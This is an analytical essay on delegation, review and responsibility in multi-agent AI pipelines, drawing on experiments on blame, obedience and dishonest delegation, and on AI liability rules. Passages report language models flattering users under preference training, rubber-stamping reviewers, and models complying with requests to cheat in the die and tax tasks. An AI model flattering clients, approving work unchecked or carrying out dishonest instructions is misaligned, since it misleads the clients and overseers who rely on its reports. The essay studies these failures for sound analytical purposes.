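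Suppose 100 workers each meet one problem a day and can solve 80% of them. The other 20 problems go to a second level, which solves 15 and passes five to a third. If each referral takes a tenth of a helper's day, the second level needs two people and the third needs one person working half-time. The firm has to train one person for the hardest problems instead of a hundred, and 80% of the problems involve no handoff.

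The model makes predictions that a simple account of information loss does not. Workers should learn less and ask more often if communication becomes easier, and solve more problems on their own if knowledge becomes easier to acquire. No one in the model hides anything or competes for promotion, so it applies easily to software, with a cheap AI model handling the routine cases and an expensive one handling the rest.

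Referring hard problems to specialists only works if workers recognise what they can't solve. If they fail to recognise half of the 20 hard problems that arrive each day, the firm gives ten wrong answers a day, and the specialists never see those problems. A cheap agent as overconfident as the smaller Qwen model in Chu and Shen's table experiment would refer almost none of the hard problems.

Filtering can also justify a level that solves no problems itself. Suppose five of 100 branch offices have a serious problem and a director has time to read 20 branch reports. If the director picks reports at random, they will find one of the five on average. An assistant who flags 80% of the troubled branches and 10% of the sound ones will pass on 13 or 14 reports on average, four of them from troubled branches. The director has time to read them all and so finds four times as many problems, although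 the assistant leaves out one troubled branch in five.

According to Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering*, when an organisation employs its own experts, a bigger hierarchy gathers more information but transmits it less reliably, so some intermediate size is best. The article does not specify that size. For agents, the best size depends on how much the last agent can read. A filter that was essential for a model with a short context may only discard facts once a newer model can read all 100 reports.

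### Sorting steps by value

Manufacturers use value-stream mapping to find steps that add nothing. *Learning to See* (Mike Rother and John Shook, 1998) popularised the method, which is based on Toyota's practice. A team follows a product from order to delivery, draws every step, and records how long the work takes and how long the product waits. The team then sorts the steps into three classes: those that add value for the customer, those that add none but are necessary for now, and waste. A common test is whether the step changes the product in a way the customer would pay for.

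The map exposes delays well, because a part may wait days for a few minutes of work. Such delays are rare between agents. Some office versions of the method also record "percent complete and accurate", the share of a step's output that the next step can use without correcting it or asking for more information. That number is easy to collect at an agent handoff, but a recipient that doesn't check the work will report 100%.

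Checking doesn't fit well into the three classes. An inspector who finds nothing wrong hasn't changed the product, so the test doesn't count inspection as adding value, regardless of what it prevents. In the main example's pipeline, the test would count the writer as adding value, because clients pay for readable prose, and the reviewer at best as necessary without adding value. On the accuracy of the figures, the pass-through test ranked the reviewer above the writer.

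Lean manufacturers answer that a process should prevent defects so that nobody has to look for them later. A program that copies figures straight from the filing into the report would prevent copying errors, and it might make most of the reviewer's work unnecessary. But the team should first measure what the reviewer catches, because the map records only the team's opinion of each step and includes no trial with that step removed.

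### Careers, fatigue and deference

Agents have no careers, so Downs's climbers and conservers have no direct counterpart in a pipeline, but training can produce a similar bias. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, and that training on such preferences can teach a model to flatter. If that carries over to messages between agents, an analyst agent might soften bad news for a client who has said in the prompt that the company looks promising. A developer can test this by changing the client's stated opinion while keeping the figures the same.

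Calvo and Wellisz's model of shirking workers fits agents even less well, because an agent gains no leisure by skipping a check. An agent may still skip one, and random inspection would reveal that. But the threat of inspection, which makes people work harder, has no obvious effect on an agent that keeps no memory between runs.

A relief anaesthetist is rested and also offers a second opinion. Models don't tire, but they can become less reliable as a context fills up, and a new agent with a short context avoids that. Starting a new session may add little by itself. In Song's experiment, Claude found 27.1% of the planted errors in a new session and 28.3% in the session that had produced the work.

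Hospital staff and agents both defer, apparently for different reasons. Gerry Armitage's 2008 study of double-checking, based on error reports and interviews with 40 hospital staff, found that people deferred to senior colleagues, felt less responsible when someone else was also checking, checked without much attention, or lacked time. Among Gong and colleagues' agents, the stated source of a draft seemed to matter little. A hospital might improve its checks by encouraging junior nurses to challenge senior ones, but removing job titles from an agent's prompt probably won't make it more independent.

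## Responsibility along a chain of delegation

Some of the hospital staff in Armitage's study felt less responsible for a dose when a colleague was also checking it. An extra step can have this effect even if it doesn't change the result, so it helps to distinguish who caused the outcome, whom people blame for it, and who has to answer for it and can face sanctions.

Suppose the report in the main example gives a company's debt as $310 million instead of the $130 million in the filing, and the client loses money as a result. The researcher agent may have caused the error, the client may blame the employee who sent the report, and the firm that sold it may have to pay. A longer chain could make the cause harder to find without changing who has to pay. Most of the experiments are about blame, so they can't settle who caused an error or who has to pay for it.

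### Letting someone else make the unfair choice

In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), groups of four people divided 20 points. The first player could choose a fair split of five points each, choose an unfair split that gave nine points each to the first two players and one each to the two receivers, or leave the choice to the second player. One receiver could then pay a point to take away up to seven points from the others. In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split.

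The table shows the average number of points that receivers took away after an unfair split.

| Who or what chose the unfair split | From first player | From second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
| Second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| First player, in the version with the die | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
| Die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

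Delegating to the second player moved most of the punishment to that player without reducing the total, while delegating to the die reduced the total by about a quarter. An AI agent is like the second player because it makes a choice, and like the die because nobody can take anything away from it. We can't tell from the experiment which similarity would matter more to a client.

Many first players delegated to avoid punishment. Only 17% delegated when receivers couldn't punish anyone, compared with 56% when they could. Delegating also earned more points on average (5.93) than choosing the fair split (4.80) or the unfair one (4.73). When people played ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and receivers did not learn to punish delegators more.

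But the receivers were hardly worse off. When they could punish, 61% of groups ended up with the fair split if delegation was possible and 63% if it wasn't, because most of the second players chose fairly. Delegation can therefore shift blame without doing much more harm.

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, did find more harm when people delegated. In their experiments, people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. A likely reason the results differ is that these people could hire an agent who shared little, while Bartling and Fischbacher's players had to take the delegate they were given. Similarly, a developer who tries several pipelines and keeps the one whose reports clients like best may end up with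 flattering reports without asking for them.

Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving credit*, repeated the punishment game online with American students and found the same pattern. They also let receivers give rewards, and receivers rewarded first players less for a fair split when a delegate had chosen it. So people who delegate get less credit for good outcomes as well as less blame for bad ones.

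In all these games, the receivers knew who had made the decision. The client in the main example sees only a finished report, so we shouldn't assume that the client would blame the right stage.

### Responsibility as a change in probability

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a way to measure responsibility. At each move, take the probability that the bad outcome will occur, given how people usually behave, and see how far the move raises it. A player's share of responsibility is

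(rise caused by that player) / (sum of the rises caused by all players).

A player whose moves lower the probability gets zero. The measure leaves out changes due to chance, and if the bad outcome doesn't occur, nobody is responsible for it.

In one version of the game, the first player could only choose the fair split or delegate the decision. People who guessed how others had played expected 62% of first players to delegate and 39% of their delegates to choose the unfair split. That puts the initial probability of an unfair split at 0.62 × 0.39, or 24%. Delegating raises it to 39%, and an unfair choice by the delegate raises it to 100%. The first player's share of the responsibility is (39 − 24)/(100 − 24), or 20%, and the delegate's is 80%.

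The receivers in this version directed 35% of their punishment at the first player, not 20%. In the main version, the measure gives the first player only 2% of the responsibility after delegation, but receivers directed 25% of their punishment at that player. People evidently blame someone for delegating a decision even when doing so hardly changes the odds. The measure still explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a measure of unkind intentions and 21% for one based only on the outcome. Bartling and Fischbacher say they don't intend their measure to capture every aspect of responsibility.

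Applied to a pipeline, the measure gives a strange result. Suppose the researcher gets the debt wrong in 10% of reports, the analyst and the writer copy whatever they receive, and only the reviewer can catch the error. If a wrong figure reaches the client, the shares depend on how often the reviewer usually misses such errors:

| Errors the reviewer misses | Researcher's share | Reviewer's share |
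|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 91% |
| 50% | 47% | 53% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

The analyst and the writer get zero in every row because they never change the probability. The reviewer's share falls as the reviewer gets worse, and a reviewer that approves everything has no responsibility, since nobody could have expected it to catch the error. These shares are a reasonable account of what changed the odds, but using them to decide who should answer for the report would reward a firm for making its reviews useless.

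Bartling and Fischbacher's measure also did less well in a longer chain. In *Blame and Praise*, Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022) had five people vote in turn, by simple majority, on a fair or an unfair split, and let recipients punish or reward each voter. How a person had voted predicted punishment better than the measure did. Among voters for the unfair split, the third, whose vote completed the majority, lost 1.52 points, compared with 1.18 for the first and 0.99 for the second. Votes cast after the outcome was settled drew less punishment, and the person who started the majority got no significant extra blame.

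The recipients behind these averages disagreed a lot. Of the 30 who could only punish, half punished little or not at all. Some of the others mainly punished the decisive voter, some punished everyone who had voted for the unfair split, and two mainly punished the first person to vote for it.

Final approval is the closest thing in a pipeline to a decisive vote, so clients may well blame whoever signed off a report more than whoever introduced the error. But each voter in the experiment knew which option was unfair, while an analyst who copies a wrong debt figure may have no reason to doubt it. The experiment doesn't show how people would judge that analyst.

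### People who pass on orders

In the 1960s Stanley Milgram told participants to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. About 65% of participants in the standard version continued to 450 volts. In one variant the participant did another part of the task while someone else gave the shocks. Macmillan's textbook table *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions* lists full obedience in that variant as 92.5%.

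Kilham and Mann (1974) tested the effect of an intermediate position more directly, with Australian students. "Transmitters" passed the experimenter's orders to another person, and "executants" received the orders and pressed the switch. Each group had 25 people, and the table shows how many continued to the end.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitters | 68% | 40% | 54% |
| Executants | 40% | 16% | 28% |

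The gap of 26 percentage points has a 95% interval from about 7 to 45, so its direction is fairly certain but its size isn't. The conditions also differed in more than distance from the victim. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) reports that the executants took their orders from an actor they believed was another participant. Some may have refused because a fellow student has less authority than an experimenter.

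The sample may have been unusual too. The executants' 28% is the lowest rate Blass found for any standard version of the experiment, and the highest is 91%. Kilham and Mann's was also the only one of the nine replications he compared that found a difference between men and women. The difference between the two roles is more informative than either percentage.

The psychologist Don Mixon argued that Milgram's participants trusted the experimenter's assurance that the shocks were painful but not dangerous. When he read people different descriptions of the experiment, the share who predicted complete obedience ranged from 0%, when the danger to the learner was clear, to 90%, when he played down the signs of harm. V. Lee Hamilton replied that the participants still did what they were told. She compared them to employees who make an unsafe product and assume that their company wouldn't really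 endanger its customers. The comparison also fits a pipeline, where a stage can pass on harmful work on the assumption that another stage has made it safe.

Milgram's explanation was that people under orders enter an "agentic state", in which they feel responsible to the authority but not for what they do. *Shock Treatment* (2015) disputes this, partly because historians have found that Nazi officials knew what they were doing, believed in it and showed initiative. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) shows that people still obey. In one condition of its experiment, 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts.

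Giving the orders doesn't seem to make people more careful either. Blass describes an unpublished 1982 study by Shelton in which participants read a detailed account of Milgram's work and then supervised a "teacher" giving shocks. The teacher, an actor, became distressed and begged to stop, but 22 of the 24 participants ordered the session to continue to the end.

### Whether responsibility disappears between two people

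Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, asked people how responsible they felt. Groups of three women took turns as commander, agent and victim, and the victim received real but only mildly painful shocks. On average, participants rated their own responsibility at 89% when they chose freely as agents, 81.5% when they gave orders and 41% when they followed them. Commander and agent together therefore claimed 122.5%, more than an agent acting alone, so by this measure responsibility was not lost when one person gave the order and another carried it out.

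The results were gloomier on an indirect measure. People tend to perceive a shorter delay between an action and its effect when they act freely, so researchers use the estimated delay to gauge how far someone feels that the action is their own. Agents estimated 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 under orders. Commanders estimated 477 when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched. On this measure, commanders felt no more that the shock was their own action when they ordered it than when they watched. People also chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents, 31.6 out of 60 compared with 29.2.

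In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) added people who only passed on an order from the experimenter. These intermediaries' sense of agency, measured in the same way, did not differ from that of commanders who decided for themselves, whether a human or a robot carried out the order. In a brain-scanning study with 23 usable participants, intermediaries and commanders also both showed a weaker response to the victim's pain, in regions associated with empathy, than people who had delivered shocks themselves in an earlier study.

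The commanders, unlike the intermediaries, had a free choice, so most people would say the commanders were more responsible. If the two groups feel the same, feelings are a poor guide to responsibility. Feelings may still affect behaviour, which is a reason to be careful about putting people several steps away from harm they could prevent.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied a similar distance between people and machines. Participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they had to instruct it:

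- About 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules, such as which number to report for each roll.
- About half were honest when they picked the data from which the machine would learn.
- Only 12% to 16% were honest when they set a dial between accuracy and profit.

Participants who used the dial did not have to tell the machine to lie. The result suggests that vague goals make cheating easier, although some participants may have taken the label "profit" as permission to use the dial. A manager who tells an orchestrator agent to "make the report persuasive" gives a similarly vague instruction, which agents further down the chain have to turn into particular claims.

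The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. People did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but when the instructions called for complete dishonesty in the die task, 93% of the models complied, compared with 42% of human agents. In a task about reporting income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%. Explicit prohibitions that named the task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Those models are now old, so the percentages probably don't describe current ones.

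A person in the middle of a chain can be useful without adding any information, because they might refuse to pass on a request. In Kilham and Mann's experiment, 46% of the transmitters stopped before the end. A developer who replaces an employee with an agent should check whether the agent would refuse the same requests, which a test of accuracy on ordinary reports won't show.

### Many hands and the nearest human

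The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejects putting all the responsibility on the person at the top, because this ignores how little that person may have known or controlled. He also rejects assigning it to the organisation as a whole, because this lets individuals avoid the question of what each of them did.

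Thompson would instead ask, for each person separately, whether their act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether they acted without the kind of ignorance or compulsion that would excuse them. The fact that somebody else would have done the same is not enough to excuse them. If one employee designed the pipeline, another wrote a prompt that tells the reviewer to trust the analyst, and a third sends out the reports without reading them, each can truthfully say that the error would not have reached the client without the others. For Thompson, all three may still be responsible, and their shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100%, whereas in Bartling and Fischbacher's measure they do.

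In practice, blame may fall on whoever was closest to a failure, a person Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at a phone and so bore some of the blame. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for weak safety procedures and for failing to supervise its drivers properly. People are bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works, and Uber had designed a job that required them to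 do it.

A firm can create the same position at the end of a pipeline. Suppose an employee has five minutes to approve each forty-figure report, and checking one figure against the filing takes a minute. If one figure is wrong and the employee checks five at random, the chance of finding it is 12.5%. The log will show that a human approved the report, but a fair judgment of that employee has to take the schedule into account.

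### When delegation becomes laundering

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) describes a way that people in charge can escape blame. People launder their agency when they hand part of a matter they are responsible for to another person or process, and obscure their own responsibility by presenting that person or process as having a quality that justifies relying on it, such as neutrality or accuracy. The paper's examples include Facebook's automated advertising categories and the use of algorithms to evaluate schoolteachers.

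Delegation alone doesn't meet this definition. A firm that uses an agent to collect figures and accepts responsibility for them has obscured nothing. The charge becomes plausible if the firm advertises that "an independent AI reviewer checks every report" and then blames the reviewer when a client complains. The firm can do this just as easily whether the reviewer checked the report or only relayed it, because the client sees only that a review took place.

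Laundering does not require an intent to deceive, because the conditions describe only what an arrangement does and how someone presents it. Whether a firm that meets them has done something wrong depends on what it knew or should have known. If a firm adds a reviewer in good faith and later finds that the reviewer approved all of the last 200 drafts, it has a reason to test the reviewer. If it doesn't, and keeps advertising the review, it can no longer say that it was simply mistaken about the design.

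Intent is also easier to detect than one might expect. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, the threat of punishment alone more than tripled delegation, so many people who delegated would not have done so without blame to avoid. We can test a firm the same way, by asking whether it would still pay for the reviewer if it had to answer for every error as though the reviewer did not exist. It might, because the reviewer catches errors or improves the layout. If the firm keeps the reviewer only for what it can say about the reviewer afterwards, the charge of laundering is fair.

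A relay that adds nothing can still be responsible for the outcome, because responsibility depends on what the relay could have done. A courier who delivers a sealed envelope helps to cause whatever follows, but has a complete excuse because they can't read the message and have no reason to stop it. A transmitter in Kilham and Mann's experiment also passed on a message unchanged, but lacked that excuse because they understood the message and were free to refuse. Someone whose job is to check the message has even less excuse than the transmitter, because passing it on unread is a failure to do that job.

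A reviewer agent may have the filing and the power to reject a draft, so it has practical discretion. But it can't pay compensation, lose a licence or suffer from a bad reputation. A developer can retrain it or switch it off, which may prevent further errors but doesn't help a client who has already relied on one. Accountability in the sense used here therefore has to rest with people or organisations, whatever the moral status of such agents.

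A Canadian tribunal reached a similar conclusion in 2024, in a case about a single chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. A chain of several chatbots would not obviously have strengthened the airline's argument.

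### Named owners and traceable authority

The simplest proposal is to name a human owner for every agent. Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) asks organisations to keep people meaningfully accountable for what agents do and to divide the duties clearly among those involved. With a named owner, the client would know whom to approach, and three employees would not each assume that another was in charge. But an owner who lacks the time or authority to change the pipeline can become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they could not prevent. Whoever answers for the reviewer should at least be able to test it and take it out of service.

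Other proposals make authority traceable. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues extend the login protocols that websites already use, so that an agent can prove who it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. An employee could authorise the researcher to read one company's filings until Friday, and another system could check that permission before releasing any data. This would show who authorised an action and whether the agent exceeded its permission, but not whether the debt figure was right, since an agent can make a mistake while acting within its authority.

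In long chains, responsibility can also be diluted each time one agent passes a task to the next. To prevent this, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for renewed authority. For the reasons above, an agent can take on liability only if a person or company is answerable for it, so a firebreak needs a named party with enough money or insurance to pay.

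The EU AI Act assigns duties along the supply chain, mostly for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and decisions about people's credit. The provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for recruitment and credit decisions. Since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models have also had to give documentation to developers who build on those models.

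These rules would stop a company from claiming that it knew nothing about a component it had bought, and the requirement that overseers have authority and training addresses Elish's concern about people who oversee a system in name only. But most of these duties wouldn't apply to the main example, because a report on a listed company is not a high-risk use. They would apply if a bank adapted the same pipeline to judge whether individuals should get loans, and the bank could also take on the duties of a provider because it had changed the system's purpose.

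The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim full compensation from any one of them, and the companies divide the cost among themselves. This deals with the problem of many hands for the victim, who doesn't have to work out each company's share. But the rules cover injury, property damage and loss of personal data, not purely financial loss, so the client who relied on the wrong debt figure would have to depend on the contract or on other law.

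### Why a contribution score does not settle the matter

Measuring what each stage adds does not by itself show who is responsible for a wrong report. In the earlier example, the researcher had by far the highest pass-through score and the writer scored zero. That the researcher contributes most to correct reports seems a poor reason to assign it most of the blame for a wrong one. If the writer typed the wrong figure in this particular report, its score of zero does not excuse whoever configured it.

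The scores are averages over many reports, while a complaint is usually about one. If a reviewer catches 70% of errors, we can't tell from that rate whether a particular miss was careless or unavoidable. Tracing the report through the logs may show where the error began, but even a perfect trace can establish only what caused the error, not who is responsible for it.

Accountability also depends on promises and duties that experiments on the pipeline can't reveal. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The firm had used a language model for part of the work. The government didn't need to know which step had produced the references to hold Deloitte responsible, because Deloitte had sold it the report.

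A low score can count against the people in charge rather than excuse them. If a firm promised its clients a review and the reviewer adds nothing, the score is evidence that the firm did not deliver one. If the firm had already run the test, the score is also evidence that the firm knew this.
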